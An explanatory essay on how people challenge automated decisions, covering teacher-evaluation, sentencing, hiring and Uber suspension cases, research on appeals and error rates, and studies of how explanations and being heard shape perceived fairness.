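Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret, and when teachers sued, their expert couldn't reproduce the scores. During the lawsuit, the district admitted that scores could contain mistakes. It had also told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without recalculating every score in the district, which might change other teachers' results.

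In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim to trial, since they had no meaningful way to check scores that could cost them their jobs. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they couldn't verify. Nobody had to prove that a particular teacher's score was wrong. (A language model that judges each loan file separately is easier to correct in this respect, since rerunning the bakery's file doesn't change the café's result.)

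A criminal defendant had less success in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had consulted a risk score from a program called COMPAS before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The developer wouldn't reveal how the program weighted its inputs. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the score, partly because Loomis could check that his answers and criminal record were correct. It required future reports to carry written warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not determine a sentence.

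A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful, but not whether a particular score is too high or too low. Checking the inputs has limits too. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board turned him down in 2016. He couldn't show how much the error affected his score because the weights were secret. Someone with access to the program could have found out by correcting the answer and running the program again.

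### Employers and Uber

One job applicant ran a test of this kind without access to the software. She applied to the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which rejected her at once. She then sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued, alleging that the software rejected women 55 or over and men 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

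Such a clean result is unlikely with a language model, whose answers can vary by chance. Software that many employers use with their own settings is also harder to test. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software screens applicants, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show why the software rejected it. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, which could let his lawyers look for a pattern across applicants that he can't see from his own rejections. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

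In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company. They argue that the scores it gives job seekers are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and dispute their credit files. Eightfold denies breaking the law. If the applicants win, people like them could look for mistakes in their files without first proving discrimination.

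According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights group about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without enough human involvement or information. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

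Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that the regulator says software sometimes removed drivers permanently, while Uber says it never did. A complete log of who or what made each decision would settle that question. The fine does not establish which drivers had cheated, so a driver suspended for a detour judged unnecessary would still have to show that the usual road had been closed.

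*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation chose for it or the assumptions behind it. The paper recommends that organisations keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating complaints. That approach suits these disputes, which involved evidence that no explanation generated by either system would have contained. The useful evidence in the Horizon case was an error log, and the royal commission's most damaging finds on Robodebt included a legal memo.

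### Errors that never become cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Of the 109 resolved cases in which the people affected had at least some access to evidence about the system, 101 (93%) succeeded. Of the 11 in which they had no access, only one did.

Stewart warns that this contrast almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court and doesn't show that access causes success. Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so some of them may have had better lawyers or stronger cases to begin with. Another 17 cases without access were still unresolved, more than had been resolved. Of all resolved cases, 85% succeeded, which can't be typical of everyone who thinks an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

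Evidence doesn't help people who have no legal claim. In all six cases against online platforms, the people suing had full access to evidence about the algorithm and lost anyway, because US law shields platforms from much of the liability for what users post.

Stewart proposes giving affected people the right to have their own case re-run with details changed, without access to the system's code. The baker could use this right to test whether her address affected the decision before hiring a lawyer, though she would need many runs of each version of her case.

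People who never appeal don't appear in case reports at all. American health insurance shows how much this can hide. The research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans, which cover older and disabled Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. If every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, about 10% of all refusals were wrong. If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is about 82%. The appeals alone can't tell us where in that range the truth lies. (Staff and software both contributed to these decisions.)

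Checking a random sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate than counting complaints. For a 2012 report, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports, whether or not they had ever complained. Most would probably never have checked on their own. About 26% found a potentially important error, and 21% got at least one report changed after disputing it.

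People who know about a mistake may still not challenge it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, which describes research on public services in the United States and India, found that people needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but that an explanation wasn't enough because some lacked legal knowledge and others were afraid to complain. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* also lists unclear letters, trade secrecy and the government's greater resources as obstacles. It recommends letting people rely on any fact that matters under the law, including facts the automated system never considered. For example, if a disability programme pays for whatever care is medically necessary, a claimant should be able to show that she needs help at night even if the software has no field for it.

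### What makes a decision feel fair

Surveys and vignette experiments, in which people read and judge an imagined case, reach some of the people who never sue. In a 2023 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute of about 4,000 British adults, 59% said that clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) uses data on American consumers' preferences to argue that policy should treat high-stakes decisions differently from minor ones.

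In "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People rated the human judge as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a ruling that people could understand. They also seemed to prefer human judges largely because they believed humans were more accurate and thorough. If so, the preference might weaken as people see AI systems make fewer mistakes. However, the participants were reading about hypothetical cases and had nothing at stake, and people who had just lost a real case to an AI judge might rate it as less fair.

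Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Their reasons for considering a review fair included being properly understood and treated with dignity, as well as having the best chance of a favourable outcome. A reviewer who is likely to change the decision is naturally appealing, but not necessarily the most accurate.

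An older experiment separated the effect of being heard from the effect of having influence. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had 179 students do a task with a goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who hadn't spoken did.

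A bank could therefore make the baker feel better treated by inviting comments that nobody reads. A language model could make the invitation more convincing. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people, though the effect weakened when they learned that an AI had written the reply.

### Empty and false reasons

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, even an empty one. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a library photocopier. The person gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The table shows how many people agreed.

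| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked almost perfectly for the small favour but not at all for the larger one. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) ran a comparable test with an app that recommended meals, and their 30 participants reported similar levels of trust whether the app's explanations were real or empty. But choosing lunch is also a small matter, and with ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. A refused loan is a larger matter, like the request to copy 20 pages, so the baker would probably notice if the bank told her only that she had failed to meet its criteria.

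A specific but false reason is harder to spot. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a program for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then showed law students different explanations of it. Some explanations revealed those factors, while others cited related facts that seemed legitimate. The students were nearly ten times as likely to trust the program when they saw the misleading explanations, even though they had legal training and knew a good deal about bail.

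Satisfaction with a decision is poor evidence that it was right. Satisfaction still matters, because people who feel fairly treated are more willing to obey the law and to accept an unwelcome result. But a bank that chooses its appeal procedure by customer ratings alone may end up with one that applicants like but that rarely corrects wrong decisions.

The bank could compare procedures on both counts. It might offer half of its refused applicants a call with a sympathetic employee and send the other half a list of the facts the model took from their files, with a simple way to correct them. It would then ask both groups how fairly the bank treated them and count the confirmed errors each group found. Applicants who got the call could well give higher ratings, while those who got the list find errors such as the old debt that the baker has already repaid.
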